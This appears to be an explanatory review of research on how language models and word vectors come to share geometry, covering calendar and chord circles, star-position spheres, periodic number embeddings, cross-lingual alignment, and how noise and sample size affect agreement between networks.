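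### Months and chords measured against a prediction

In *Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry*, Storan and colleagues measured how closely predicted shapes matched actual ones. They calculated month vectors from a 17-million-token sample of Wikipedia, rotated the predicted circles to fit them as closely as possible, and took the cosine of the angle between each month's predicted and actual vectors. A cosine of 1 means the two point in the same direction. The average over the first two circles was 0.96. With shuffled month labels it was 0.35, which is above zero because the researchers fitted a new rotation to each shuffle.

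They counted "may" as a month only when it appeared next to a number or another month, which kept 16 per cent of its occurrences. Without this filter, the average cosine was 0.90. The sizes of the predicted circles came from the same text as the vectors, so the test measures how closely the months follow the symmetry of the calendar. It does not test whether one text can be used to predict the geometry learned from another.

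Music has a more complicated symmetry. Storan and colleagues counted how often chords occur near each other in 371 Bach chorales and analysed the 24 major and minor triads. Transposing a piece moves every chord up or down by the same interval, and inverting it reverses the direction of each interval, which swaps major chords with minor ones. If neither operation changes how often two chords occur near each other, the theory predicts that the major chords lie on one circle and the minor chords on another of the same size in the same plane.

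In the strongest pattern, each semitone turns a chord by 150 degrees. A fifth is seven semitones, so it turns a chord by 1,050 degrees, which is 30 degrees short of three full turns. Chords a fifth apart, such as C and G, are therefore neighbours, and the twelve major chords follow the circle of fifths from music theory. The predicted and actual vectors had an average cosine of 0.98 in this plane, compared with 0.40 for shuffled chords. In the next two planes, the cosine fell to 0.94 and 0.80.

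Storan and colleagues also tested whether the symmetry in some chorales could predict the chord vectors of others. Their prediction from 12 chorales reached a cosine of 0.89 on held-out chorales. Without assuming symmetry, they needed about 50 chorales to do as well. This is good evidence that separate samples of the same music lead to the same geometry. An earlier study they cite found the circle of fifths in chord vectors from about 89,000 popular songs, so the pattern is not limited to Bach.

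They then ran the chorales through ChordBERT, a small transformer that works on chord sequences. Its vectors matched a prediction at 0.91, against 0.29 for shuffled chords. But they had fitted this prediction to ChordBERT's own activations, at a layer chosen because it showed the pattern strongly. The result shows that ChordBERT's chord vectors have the expected symmetry, but not that the Bach counts predict details the symmetry leaves open, such as how far the minor circle is turned relative to the major one.

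### The night sky

In the broadest comparison of large models, *Sky sphere representation in language models*, Berdnikov and Liokumovich (2026) examined how seven open-weight models from five developers represent the positions of stars. They took the names of 85 bright stars, all 88 constellations, and 15 galaxies, nebulae and star clusters, inserted each into 25 unfinished sentences, such as "the closest constellation to X is", and recorded the activation at the last token.

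They then fitted a linear map from the top eight principal components to the objects' positions on a sphere, and tested it by leaving out one object at a time and predicting its position. In six of the seven models, the map explained 65 to 85 per cent of the variation in position at the best layers, with a median error of 12 to 21 degrees. For comparison, a typical constellation has a radius of 10 to 15 degrees.

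A flat star chart could have produced some of this success, because its coordinates are correlated with those of the sphere. But a flat chart places neighbouring stars far apart if they lie on either side of the line where it was cut. Berdnikov and Liokumovich found no sign of the chart's east–west coordinate in the distances among the activations, which favours a sphere.

Storan and colleagues reanalysed the same activations. Their theory predicts more than the three components needed for a plain sphere. It predicts a series of spherical harmonics: three components that give the position on the sphere, then five with a finer pattern, then seven with an even finer one. The components appeared in roughly this order in five of the seven models. The table shows how much of the variation in each model's Gram matrix depends only on the angle between two objects in the sky, and how well a linear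 map recovers the positions. The second score is higher than in the original study partly because it leaves no objects out.

| Model | Gram matrix explained by angle | Position explained by a linear map |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B | 58% | 93% |
| Mistral Large 2 | 49% | 91% |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 48% | 90% |
| Qwen3-32B | 44% | 87% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 40% | 90% |
| Mixtral-8x22B | 24% | 84% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 7% | 63% |

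Mixtral is almost as good as the leading models when judged by the linear map alone, but angles explain only half as much of its Gram matrix as they do for Mistral Large 2, from the same company. Storan and colleagues call Mixtral borderline and gpt-oss-120b the true outlier.

Lack of knowledge is an unlikely explanation for the weak sphere in OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b. When asked directly for coordinates, the model placed more than 70 per cent of the objects to within one degree, about as well as the other reasoning models. OpenAI trained it on a special conversation format, but putting the prompts into that format made the sphere even weaker. At least for these prompts, then, a competent model need not form the sphere.

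The other models' spheres also depended on the prompts. Berdnikov and Liokumovich started with a more varied set and kept the kinds that gave better results, which were about close neighbours in the night sky. With general prompts such as "the temperature of X is", the top eight components contained almost no information about position. This may be because the last token's activation partly reflects the words the model is about to produce. Stars in the same region have similar lists of neighbours, so a prompt about neighbours could bring their vectors together. Berdnikov and Liokumovich left open how the sphere's directions relate to the output words.

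Storan and colleagues also looked for the sphere in text. In the Wikipedia sample, how often two objects appeared together was unrelated to their closeness in the sky, partly because names such as "peacock" and "mimosa" usually don't refer to stars. They then screened 24 old astronomy books for a correlation between co-occurrence and closeness, and kept the four that showed one, which total 131,000 tokens. Vectors for 39 objects in these books matched their true positions with an average cosine of 0.55, against 0.22 for shuffled objects. For Mistral Large 2, the figures were 0.92 and 0.12.

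The screening biases the test in the books' favour, because the researchers selected them using the same property they then tested. A fairer baseline would repeat the selection for each shuffle. Chance alone is still unlikely to explain the whole result. About one of the 24 books should pass a 5 per cent test by luck, but four did, all with p-values of about 0.01 or lower. In a simulation, 32 to 64 times as much text of this kind produced a match as close as the one in Mistral Large 2. Large models may well have trained on that much, but the simulation does not establish that they learned the sphere from it.

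### How much selection could explain

Some of these results are easy to get by chance because the sets of concepts are small. Seven points around a centre have 360 possible orders if we ignore the starting point and the direction, so a random plot would show the weekdays in calendar order one time in 360. The first five principal components give ten pairs to plot, which makes 300 plots for a model with 30 layers. Plots from neighbouring layers are similar, so these aren't 300 independent chances, but one correct order among them would still be weak evidence. Twelve months have almost 20 million possible orders, so no realistic amount of searching would find the right one by luck.

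A fitted map can also score well by chance. For seven points, a linear map from five coordinates explains, on average, five-sixths of the variation in a random target, so a good fit to the weekdays means little when tested on the same items used to fit the map. The sky study tested its maps on objects left out of the fit. Searching for the best subspace also raises the score. Storan and colleagues repeated this search for every shuffle of the stars, so their baseline for Mistral Large 2 accounts for it, but they did not report repeating the choice of layer.

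The choice of word families is harder to correct for. Storan and colleagues picked months, chords and stars because their statistics have a clear symmetry, and they expect many word families to have none. Engels and colleagues searched without specifying a family and were unsure why they didn't find more interpretable shapes among their 1,000 groups. The results support the claim that models often reproduce a strong symmetry when the data have one, but they don't show what share of a model's concepts have a geometry that other models would match.

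### Comparing the models directly

Even a good match between each model and the same ideal shape leaves a lot of room for the models to differ. Suppose that the Gram matrices of two models each consist of a part that depends on the angles between stars, which is the same in both, and a remainder. If the common part accounts for 49 per cent of the variation in each, the correlation between the two matrices is

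0.49 + 0.51ρ

where ρ is the correlation between the remainders. The result could be anywhere from about 0 to 1. Mistral Large 2 and GLM-4.5-Air both have a common part of about this size, so their scores in the table don't tell us how similar they are to each other.

A proper test would give both models the same items in the same sentences, and fix the layers in advance or choose them using other concepts. It would then compare centered Gram matrices computed from all the coordinates rather than a selected plane. Shuffling the items in one model would show how much agreement to expect by chance. Including sets of concepts with no expected shape, such as a dozen household objects, would show whether the models agree only on concepts that form circles and spheres or on most concepts.

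The most informative part of such a test would be comparing how the models' representations depart from the ideal shape. If the statistics of text fix the geometry in detail, models trained on similar text should share these departures, such as the kinks at the two world wars in the curve of historical years. But a model that doesn't split years into digits need not share the similarities between years that this splitting produces in Gemma 2 2B.

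Much of the data for a first test already exists. Berdnikov and Liokumovich released activations from all seven models for the same 188 objects and 25 sentences, but neither they nor Storan and colleagues reported how closely any two of the models agree.

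## Number representations across model families

The studies of weekdays, months and stars mostly compared each model with an ideal shape. For numbers, researchers have compared models with one another, and trained models from scratch while changing only the text, the network or the training method. Numbers suit such experiments because there are many of them and their order is known. Llama 3's tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, gives every whole number from 0 to 999 its own token, so researchers can study 1,000 number embeddings, compared with twelve for the months.

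Only some language models have embeddings for multi-digit numbers. According to *Value-Aware Numerical Representations for Transformer Language Models* (2026), newer Llama models and OpenAI's recent open models have a token for each number of up to three digits, while Google's PaLM, the early Llama models and Alibaba's Qwen models split numbers into single digits. Models that split numbers this way have no embedding for 357, for example, so studies of number embeddings leave them out.

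### Eight models compared directly

In *Unravelling the Mechanisms of Manipulating Numbers in Language Models*, Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues (2025) compared the number embeddings of eight models from three families: OLMo 2 (Allen Institute for AI), Llama 3 (Meta) and Phi 4 (Microsoft). They used representational similarity analysis. For each model, they computed the cosines between the embeddings of almost 500,000 pairs of numbers, then they measured the rank correlation between each two models' lists of cosines. For every pair of models, the correlation was higher for numbers than for 1,000 random word pieces, although the Phi models matched the others less well.

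Štefánik and colleagues also compared the frequencies in the models' number embeddings. If we line up the embeddings of the numbers 0 to 999, each coordinate becomes a sequence of 1,000 values, and a Fourier transform measures how strongly each frequency contributes to it. The researchers reduced the embeddings to their principal components, transformed them and ranked the frequencies by strength. The 63 strongest frequencies were the same in all eight models. A sequence of this length has 500 frequencies, so two random selections of 63 would share about eight.

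The researchers chose 63 as the cutoff because it was the largest with perfect agreement, so it has no deeper meaning. Beyond about 250 frequencies, random word pieces agreed more than numbers did, which fits their view that the weaker frequencies are mostly noise. The agreement on strong frequencies is still far too close to be luck.

A later version of the study, *Language Models Learn Universal Representations of Numbers*, calls the representations "almost perfectly universal". Because of hardware limits, Štefánik and colleagues left out models with more than 30 billion parameters, including OLMo 2 32B, which the same group had already found to be an exception. In *Pre-trained Language Models Learn Remarkably Accurate Representations of Numbers*, Kadlčík, Štefánik and colleagues (2025) fitted probes that recover a number's exact value from its embedding, and tested them on numbers left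 out of the fit. Probes built from sine and cosine waves were nearly perfect for most models, and did better than probes that assumed a straight or logarithmic number line. The wave-based probes worked poorly on OLMo 2 32B, whose embeddings barely showed the wave pattern, yet that model got only 0.05 per cent of additions and 0.37 per cent of subtractions wrong.

They suggest that a close match could be evidence that architecture and the training process cause the shared representation. A match alone can't establish this, because all eight models are transformers (the attention-based design behind most current language models), have a token for each number up to 999, and learned mainly from English text.

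### Spikes without a model

Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Convergent Evolution*, tried to separate the causes. They write e(n) for the embedding of the number n and measure the strength of a frequency ν by the squared length of

F_ν = (1/√N) Σ_n e(n) exp(−2πiνn)

where N is 1,000 and the sum runs from 0 to 999. A pattern that repeats every T numbers adds power at the frequency 1/T. If the power there rises visibly above that of neighbouring frequencies, the embeddings have a spike at period T.

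Fu and colleagues found spikes at periods 2, 5 and 10 in every trained language model they examined, an agreement they call spectral convergence. The models included transformers from GPT-2 to DeepSeek-V3, recurrent models such as Mamba and xLSTM (which read text in order while updating a memory), and the older word vectors GloVe and FastText.

Fu and colleagues also found spikes at the same three periods without using a model, by counting how often each number token occurred in a training corpus and taking the Fourier transform of the counts.

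The counts are periodic because people prefer round numbers. In *Large-scale patterns of number use in spoken and written English*, Woodin, Winter and colleagues (2023) found 14,819 uses of 100 in a 100-million-word corpus of British English, but only 881 of 99 and 429 of 101. People round when they don't know the exact figure or don't need it. In *Frequency of occurrence of numbers in the World Wide Web*, Dorogovtsev, Mendes and Oliveira had already found regular peaks at round numbers when they counted web pages in 2004, and attributed the pattern to the decimal system.

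A preference for multiples of ten is enough to produce all three spikes. If every multiple of ten occurs more often than other numbers by the same amount, the extra counts reinforce one another in the Fourier sum at each frequency ν for which 10ν is a whole number. These frequencies are 1/10, 2/10, 3/10, 4/10 and 5/10, which correspond to periods of 10, 5, 3.3, 2.5 and 2, all with equal power. An additional preference for multiples of five strengthens periods 5 and 2.5.

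Such counts could get into embeddings through next-token prediction. Many models, including those that Fu and colleagues trained, use the same table to read tokens and to score candidates for the next token. Even when the context gives no clue, a model predicts best by giving common tokens higher scores. The embeddings then need a direction along which common numbers lie further out than rare ones, and positions along it rise and fall with a period of ten.

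### Why a spike does not separate the digits

Fu and colleagues contrast spikes with a stronger property, which they call geometric convergence. It requires that a linear probe can sort numbers by their remainder after division by T, written n mod T. For T = 10, the remainder is the last digit. They score the probes with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for guessing:

κ = (accuracy − 1/T) / (1 − 1/T)

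A kappa of 0 means chance accuracy, and 100 per cent means perfect accuracy. A last-digit probe with a kappa of 85 per cent gets 86.5 per cent of numbers right. The researchers tested every probe on numbers left out of the fit. This is essential because a linear probe can usually fit any labels to 1,000 vectors with 1,024 coordinates.

The name "geometric convergence" is slightly misleading because two models can both pass the test and still place the numbers at different distances, as with the stretched circle of seasons. The cosine comparison by Štefánik and colleagues gives more information about distances and angles, but it doesn't test for remainder classes.

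A small construction shows why power at period T doesn't guarantee a good probe. Write each number as n = r + mT, where r is the remainder and m counts the complete blocks of T below n. With T = 10, the number 357 has r = 7 and m = 35. Now give each number a single coordinate:

e(n) = Ar + Bm

If A = 5 and B = 0.03, the hundred numbers that end in 7 lie between 35 and 38, and those that end in 8 start at 40, so nine cuts along the line separate the ten last digits. If B = 50 instead, 356 lies at 1,780, 357 at 1,785 and 358 at 1,790, so the last digits run from 0 to 9 over and over along the line. A linear classifier with ten classes can divide a line into at most ten stretches, so it gets at most 10.9 per cent of the numbers right.

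The power at period 10 and its harmonics (periods 5, 3.3, 2.5 and 2) is the same in both cases because it depends only on the distances between the ten digits' average positions. Changing B moves all ten averages by the same amount, while spreading out the numbers that share a digit. The argument works only if both terms lie along the same direction, since a probe could avoid the effect of Bm if Bm had its own direction.

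Fu and colleagues use this construction to prove that a probe can be barely above chance with any amount of power at these frequencies. But power at a frequency does not always produce a visible spike. With A = 5 and B = 50, e(n) is 5n, an ordinary number line, and the power at period 10 is no greater than at neighbouring frequencies.

Random scatter better illustrates how a Fourier spectrum can have a large spike at period 2 even when a probe classifies numbers as odd or even poorly. Suppose even numbers average 0.2 and odd numbers average −0.2, with a standard deviation of 1 around each average. The Fourier sum pools all 1,000 numbers, so most of the scatter cancels and the power at period 2 is about 41 times the background. A probe classifies each number separately, so the scatter doesn't cancel and it gets only 58 per cent of them right.

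A probe's accuracy depends on the ratio of the distance between class averages to the scatter within classes, measured along the most favourable direction. One of Fu and colleagues' networks, an LSTM (a recurrent design), had more total power at period 10 and its harmonics than a transformer trained on the same text, but its ratio was about a hundred times smaller. Probes for the last digit performed at chance on the LSTM.

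### Changing the text

To find out what produces separable digits, Fu and colleagues trained models of about 300 million parameters on 10 billion tokens of FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational web pages, using Llama 3's tokenizer. In one set of runs, they kept the transformer and training method fixed and changed what the model could learn from the text.

| Change | Kappa for the last digit |
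|---|---|
| None | 85.4% |
| Text divided into segments with at most 8 numbers each | 77.2% |
| Context limited to 64 tokens | 72.0% |
| Segments with at most 2 numbers each | 53.0% |
| Context limited to 8 tokens | 51.7% |
| Context limited to 4 tokens | 47.4% |
| Segments with at most 1 number each | 45.0% |
| Context limited to 2 tokens | 40.6% |
| Numbers swapped between texts | 28.8% |
| Numbers resampled at random | about 0 |

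The spikes hardly changed in any of these runs.

For the swap, the researchers replaced the numbers in each text with numbers that appeared one after another in other documents. The numbers still followed one another as they do in real text, but were unrelated to the words around them. For the last row, the researchers replaced every number with a random draw, keeping only the overall frequency of each number.

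The resampled text separates the effect of frequency from that of co-occurrence. Since the draws are random, 357 appears near "kilometres" exactly as often, relative to chance, as any other number. In the theory of Karkada and colleagues, word embeddings depend only on co-occurrence relative to chance, so all 1,000 numbers would get the same vector. The transformer lost the digit classes, as we would expect from that theory, but it kept the spikes. Spikes in number embeddings are therefore poor evidence that co-occurrence shapes the embeddings.

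Words carry information about last digits because writers choose round numbers for particular purposes. For example, "nearly" is much more likely to come before 100 than before 103. With only one number per segment, the model could learn from such associations but not from other numbers, and kappa still reached 45 per cent. In the swapped text, numbers still appeared with the same other numbers but not with their original words, and kappa was 28.8 per cent. Both the words and the other numbers contribute, and the words seem to contribute more.

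The contribution of other numbers is hard to measure exactly. Fu and colleagues isolated numbers by restricting the model's context to a single segment, which also removed the more distant words. Some of the drop from 85 to 45 per cent may come from the shorter context.

Two older methods that use only co-occurrence did worse on the same 10 billion tokens. Word2vec reached 29.3 per cent, and a table of positive PMI values (PMI with negative entries set to zero) reached 27.1 per cent. The transformer scored 40.6 per cent even when it was given only the previous token, so the statistics of adjacent tokens contain more information about last digits than these methods extracted from larger windows. Word order may be part of the reason, since a transformer predicts the next token while word2vec ignores which of two words came first.

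With unmodified text, kappa was 96 per cent for telling odd from even but only 64 per cent for the remainder after division by 5. A number's last digit determines that remainder, but a linear probe with five classes must put numbers ending in 3 and numbers ending in 8 in a single region, and the embeddings apparently don't place those two groups close enough together. The embeddings are therefore not simply arranged on a circle that repeats every five numbers, despite the strong spike at that period.

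Fu and colleagues then trained both the original-text model and the resampled-text model on sums of six-digit and nine-digit numbers. The original-text model learned much faster. This suggests that separable digits are useful, but the resampled text also lacked everything else a model can learn about numbers from ordinary text.

### Changing the network and the optimizer

In a second set of runs, Fu and colleagues kept the text fixed and varied the network and the optimizer, which is the rule that turns training errors into weight changes. AdamW is the standard optimizer for language models, and Muon is a newer alternative. Gated DeltaNet and Mamba-2 are modern recurrent networks whose memory follows a linear update rule.

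| Network | Kappa for the last digit, Muon | Kappa for the last digit, AdamW |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 85.4% | 72.1% |
| Gated DeltaNet | 77.8% | 69.7% |
| Mamba-2 | 76.7% | 80.1% |
| LSTM | not reported | about 0 |

The spectra of all four networks had spikes at periods 2, 5 and 10, and the LSTM's spikes were the most prominent. The LSTM's spectrum closely resembled that of the raw counts, so its number embeddings seem to contain little beyond how common each number is.

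The paper's main comparison is between the LSTM, which scored at chance, and the transformer, which scored 85 per cent but was trained with a different optimizer. When the transformer was trained with AdamW, as the LSTM was, it scored 72 per cent, which is still far above chance.

Depth doesn't explain the LSTM's failure, because a version with 4 layers instead of 12 did no better. The 12-layer LSTM did improve with residual connections, which add each layer's input to its output so that information can bypass the layer. It reached 85 per cent for odd and even numbers and 39 per cent for last digits. Residual connections probably help by giving the training signal a shorter path back to the embeddings, though Fu and colleagues did not test the mechanism. The scatter among numbers with the same last digit also became more even. The ratio of its variance in the widest direction to that in the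 narrowest fell from about 8,600 to about 1,000.

A score of 39 per cent is still well below the transformer's, so other differences must matter too. The original LSTM had 232 million parameters to the transformer's 320 million and lacked its normalization layers. Still, the result shows that a single design choice can make a network partly learn the digit structure of text that it would otherwise ignore. Nearly all current language models have residual connections, so some of the agreement among these models may depend on them.

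In the runs labelled Muon, only the weight matrices inside the layers used Muon, while the embedding table used AdamW in every run. The optimizer must therefore have changed the number embeddings indirectly, by changing how the layers above them learned. Muon was 13 points better than AdamW for the transformer and 8 points better for Gated DeltaNet, but 3 points worse for Mamba-2, so neither optimizer is better in general.

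### Remainders on which large models differ

Fu and colleagues ran the same probes on eight publicly available models that had trained on much more text. The table gives kappa for six of them on three remainders. A kappa around or below zero means the probe did no better than chance.

| Model | Last digit | Remainder after division by 3 | Remainder after division by 7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (124 million parameters) | 100% | −4% | −9% |
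| Mamba-2.8B | 100% | 99% | 6% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 100% | 74% | −10% |
| Falcon-Mamba-7B | 100% | 49% | −8% |
| Llama-3-8B | 100% | 100% | −10% |
| DeepSeek-V3 (671 billion parameters) | 100% | 99% | 84% |

All of the models separate last digits almost perfectly, despite large differences in size and design. Their tokenizers also differ somewhat, since GPT-2 has single tokens for only 819 of the 1,000 numbers. The gap between these models and the 300-million-parameter ones probably comes from training rather than size, because GPT-2 has even fewer parameters.

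The models agree much less on remainders when the divisor is unrelated to ten. Scores for division by 3 range from chance to perfect and don't follow model size, and only DeepSeek-V3 does well on division by 7. These models differ in data, size and design all at once, so the table doesn't show the cause. The disagreement may be temporary if more capable models all come to separate these remainders too.

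The result for last digits also holds beyond the embedding table. For numbers up to 999,999, which take two or three tokens, a probe could recover the last three digits from the middle-layer activation at the final token. Kappa was between 88 and 99 per cent in the seven models tested, but at chance for division by 7.

Models that represent numbers similarly may still represent other things differently. *Global Divergence, Local Convergence* (2026), which compares transformers with recurrent models like Mamba, cites the number results as convergence in one domain. It found that the two designs' representations are similar locally but differ globally.

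### Models trained only on sums

Models can learn separable digits without training on language. Fu and colleagues also trained transformers from scratch on only addition problems, using two optimizers and two random seeds for each.

When the numbers had up to nine digits, every run ended with sharp spikes, and probes recovered remainders after division by 2, 5 and 10 almost perfectly each time. The last digits also formed a circle. The researchers fitted a map from the embeddings to a flat circle with one position for each digit, and it put 84 per cent of held-out numbers in the correct position.

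The explanation lies in how the tokenizer splits long numbers. If each token holds three digits, then to produce the last token of 357,846 + 212,391 = 570,237, the model has to add 846 and 391, which makes 1,237, and keep only 237, the remainder after division by 1,000. The same applies to every other position, with a possible carry of 1. Because the model uses the same table to read numbers and to score its answers, the need to calculate these remainders directly affects the embeddings. A remainder after division by 1,000 also determines the remainders after division by 2, 5 and 10.

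Fu and colleagues took all pairs of numbers whose sum is at most 999, about half a million problems, and showed each one to the models roughly a thousand times. Single-token addition problems such as 357 + 212 = 569 involve no remainders, so nothing in the data favours a period of 10 over any other. The spectra differed between optimizers and between seeds, and last-digit probes stayed near chance. Of two AdamW runs with the same data and network but different seeds, one suddenly began to solve unseen problems late in training and the other never did.

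The researchers tested the tokenizer's role by training models on six-digit addition with two different tokenizers. Spikes and separable remainders appeared with the tokenizer that split numbers into groups of three digits, but not with the one that gave most numbers a single token. Both models trained on the same kind of sums, so the difference comes from the tokenizers.

The number base also matters. With six-digit addition in base 10, probes perfectly recovered remainders after division by 2, 5 and 10. In base 15, they perfectly recovered remainders after division by 3, 5 and 15. In base 16, the frequency peaks fell in arbitrary places and the probes did no better than chance.

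Fu and colleagues explain this pattern with the Chinese remainder theorem. If a number is the product of two factors with no common divisor greater than 1, the remainder after dividing by that number is equivalent to a pair of remainders, one for each factor. For example, a last digit of 7 in base 10 corresponds to a remainder of 1 after division by 2 and a remainder of 2 after division by 5. A network can therefore split the problem into two smaller, independent ones. Base 15 also splits, into 3 and 5, but base 16 doesn't because 2 is the only prime factor of 16.

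That explanation is plausible, but it rests on only three bases, and the structure failed to appear in just one of them, base 16. Addition in base 16 also involves carrying, and the sum of two odd numbers is even in any base, so a network could still have benefited from separating odd numbers from even ones. The failure suggests that the need to calculate remainders is not enough by itself to produce the structure. Experiments with bases such as 9 and 25, which don't split into coprime factors, and 12 and 14, which do, would test the explanation properly.

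### What the data leave to the learner

In these experiments, different parts of the shared geometry have different causes. The frequencies of number tokens are enough to produce the spikes. In models trained on text, separable digits also require number tokens to co-occur, both with words and with other numbers. The decimal system, a convention that all the training texts share, influences both because it determines which numbers people treat as round. If people counted in base 12, the spikes would presumably appear at other periods.

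The tokenizer's effect is clearest for addition, where it can create or remove the remainder problem. Its effect is less certain for ordinary text, because Fu and colleagues used the same tokenizer in every run. The tokenizer does determine whether a model has an embedding for 357.

These results support a weaker form of the data account. They support the claim that data matter, since changing the text while keeping everything else fixed could make the digits no longer separable. But data alone are not enough, because when an LSTM and a transformer were trained on the same text, only the transformer separated the digits.

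The account could be limited to competent learners, which would exclude an LSTM without residual connections. That would explain why three modern designs all succeeded on the same text, but it would make the account harder to test unless we can judge competence without looking at the geometry. OLMo 2 32B is competent by the ordinary standard of performance, yet its number embeddings lack the regular waves found in the other models. Nobody has reported whether its last digits are linearly separable, so it may have reached a similar result in a less regular form.

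The addition experiments pose a different problem for the data account, because they produced separable digit classes from data that had almost nothing in common with web text. Nine-digit sums contain no words and no preference for round numbers, so two models can learn the same digit classes without sharing the statistics that the data account relies on. The project's web page, *Convergent Evolution*, compares this to birds and bats evolving wings separately, where a shared trait is evidence of a shared constraint. For numbers, that constraint can come from how people write them or from the rules of carrying in addition.

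It is still unknown whether months and other cyclic concepts show the same gap between spikes and separable classes. The problem is less likely to affect the month circle, because the evidence for it includes the position of each month, not just a peak in a spectrum. Researchers could run a test like the one for numbers by training a model on text with the names of months resampled at random, then checking whether the circle disappears.

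## What differences in data, objective and training run change

In the number experiments, an LSTM and a transformer learned different things from the same text, so similar data do not guarantee a similar geometry. Step 1 of the data account assumes that models train on data with nearly the same statistics, but leaves open how similar they must be. Step 3 assumes that real learners reach the geometry those statistics determine, which could fail if several geometries serve the training objective equally well.

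### Word vectors in different languages

Word vectors from different languages can test the first assumption, because an English corpus and a Spanish one share almost no sentences. In *Exploiting Similarities among Languages for Machine Translation*, Mikolov, Le and Sutskever (2013) trained word2vec-style models separately on the two languages. When they plotted the vectors in two dimensions and rotated one plot by hand, the English words for one to five and their Spanish equivalents had similar arrangements.

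They then fitted a linear map from the English vectors to the Spanish ones, using 5,000 common words and their translations, and tested it on the next 1,000 words. With vectors trained on several billion words of news text, the correct translation was the closest Spanish vector to the mapped English one 53 per cent of the time, and among the closest five 75 per cent of the time. With vectors trained on 575 million words of English and 84 million of Spanish, the figures were 33 and 51 per cent.

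This map could stretch the vectors as well as rotate them, so the result doesn't show that the distances matched. *Word Translation Without Parallel Data* (2017) used rotations, and found them without a dictionary. One network adjusted the map while a second tried to tell the mapped vectors of one language from the real vectors of the other. This can succeed only if the two sets of vectors are so similar in shape that words can be matched by shape alone.

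Researchers soon found language pairs for which such methods worked badly or not at all, and mostly blamed differences between the languages. Vulić, Ruder and Søgaard (2020), in *Are All Good Word Vector Spaces Isomorphic?*, pointed out that these languages also tended to have little text. Across languages, the accuracy of translation from English correlated at 0.72 with the size of the language's Wikipedia.

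To separate the two causes, they cut the Spanish Wikipedia down to the size of smaller ones. With that little text, Spanish was as hard to align with English as Quechua was. Stopping the training early also hurt alignment. When they compared Spanish with Basque using similar amounts of text on similar topics, with word endings removed, the difference in translation score fell from 0.291 to 0.129. The score is the average of one divided by the correct translation's position in the list of candidates. Under the same controls, Spanish and Galician aligned with English about equally well, as did Bengali and Tamil.

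Together, these controls removed more than half of the gap between Spanish and Basque. But word endings are a property of the languages, not the corpora, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the gap came from the corpora alone. Vulić and colleagues accept that differences between languages matter too. These studies predate current language models and used a single fixed vector for each word, but they suggest that two corpora can have similar enough statistics without sharing any text, if both are large.

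### Language models trained on separate text

The best-known large language models are poorly suited to the same test. *Displacement Geometry Captures Platonic Shared Reality Across Models and Modalities* (2026) acknowledges that most of the language models it compares, including Llama, Gemma, Mistral and OLMo, were trained on overlapping collections of web pages, books, code and Wikipedia. Agreement among them could come partly from training on the same documents.

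Zhou, Salhan and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Lingual Alignment Without Joint Training*, avoided this problem by comparing models each trained on a single language. Their main experiments used the Goldfish models, which share a transformer design but have separate vocabularies and training corpora. An audit found at most 0.1 per cent English in the non-English corpora.

One study gave models of nine languages the same sentences in translation and calculated CKA for all 36 pairs of languages. For models trained on about 1,000 megabytes of text each, the average CKA was 0.78 on one standard set of sentences. Shuffling the sentences so that translations no longer matched lowered it to 0.17. CKA was higher for related languages, at 0.82 for English and German compared with 0.64 for Chinese and Arabic. Syntactic similarity between languages predicted CKA better than model quality did.

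The Goldfish models' common design doesn't explain the result, because five larger models from different research groups, trained on English, Chinese, Portuguese, Polish and Italian, had an average CKA of 0.71, against 0.18 after shuffling. These are all transformers too, so the comparison leaves open how much the agreement depends on that architecture. *Brains and language models converge on a shared conceptual space* (2025) also found shared structure in separate English, Chinese and French models, but these too had a single architecture.

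The agreement is much weaker for individual words. The scores above use one vector per sentence, a weighted average over its tokens. When Zhou and colleagues compared matching words within the translated sentences, CKA averaged 0.36, still clearly above the 0.03 they found after shuffling. The lower figure is arguably more relevant, because the data account is mainly about words and concepts.

They also fitted a rotation for each pair of models, using about 4,000 translated sentences. On sentences left out of the fit, the rotated vector was closest to the correct translation 89 per cent of the time. A linear map that could also stretch the vectors reduced the average squared error in position from 0.69 to 0.44, but found the correct translation only 81 per cent of the time. The rotation preserved enough of the neighbourhoods to identify most translations, even though the sentences' exact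 positions differed considerably.

Zhou and colleagues found that agreement rose with each increase in corpus size, from 5 to 10, 100 and 1,000 megabytes. Doshi and colleagues' experiments with artificial languages suggest a reason. Their networks learned the surface rules of a language before the more abstract ones. With little data, they learned only the surface rules, which differed between the languages. Similarity appeared once they had enough data to learn the abstract rules that the languages shared. The same explanation could apply to the Spanish vectors trained on a small Wikipedia.

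However, more data did not give the languages common coordinates. A single network trained on two artificial languages arranged translated sentences similarly, but a probe fitted on one language worked poorly on the other unless the training text mixed the languages within sentences. The amount of text needed was inversely proportional to the rate of mixing. A network can therefore represent two languages with similar geometry but along different directions.

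Training a model on a second language can also change the geometry of its representations of the first. *Double Trouble* (2026) compared models trained only on English with models trained on English and one of eight other languages. It aligned the models' English embeddings, then measured where other English concepts fell along contrasts such as red versus white. In all 32 comparisons, the bilingual models differed from the English-only models more than English-only models with different random seeds differed from one another. Different second languages could move the same concept in opposite directions along a contrast, so having to fit two languages into one model doesn't fully explain the shifts.

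How similar the training data must be depends on how closely the geometries need to match. Models trained on separate corpora in different languages roughly agree on which sentences belong near each other. But even adding a second language to the same English training data can change the exact position of a concept.

### Noise and the number of examples

*Signal-to-Noise Ratio and Sample Size Govern Representational Alignment in Neural Networks* (Umar and Laio, 2026) calculates how noise and sample size affect agreement in a very simple case, where two linear networks learn the same fixed weighted sum of the input coordinates. Each network has its own examples, and the answer in every example contains random noise.

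Let α be the number of examples per input coordinate, and let SNR be the signal-to-noise ratio, the variance of the true weights divided by the variance of the noise. When both networks have finished training, the correlation between the directions they have learned is

ρ = SNR / (SNR + 1/(α − 1)) if α is above 1

ρ = α · SNR / (SNR + 1/(1 − α)) if α is below 1

| Examples per input coordinate | Correlation, SNR = 1 | Correlation, SNR = 5 |
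|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.09 | 0.16 |
| 0.7 | 0.16 | 0.42 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1.1 | 0.09 | 0.33 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.83 |
| 10 | 0.90 | 0.98 |

Less noise always improves agreement, but more data does not always help. Agreement disappears at the interpolation threshold, where the number of examples equals the number of coordinates. There, the network has just enough freedom to fit every answer, including the noise, but only by using very large weights that depend mostly on the noise. Because the noise differs between the two networks, they learn unrelated directions. With more examples, the noise averages out.

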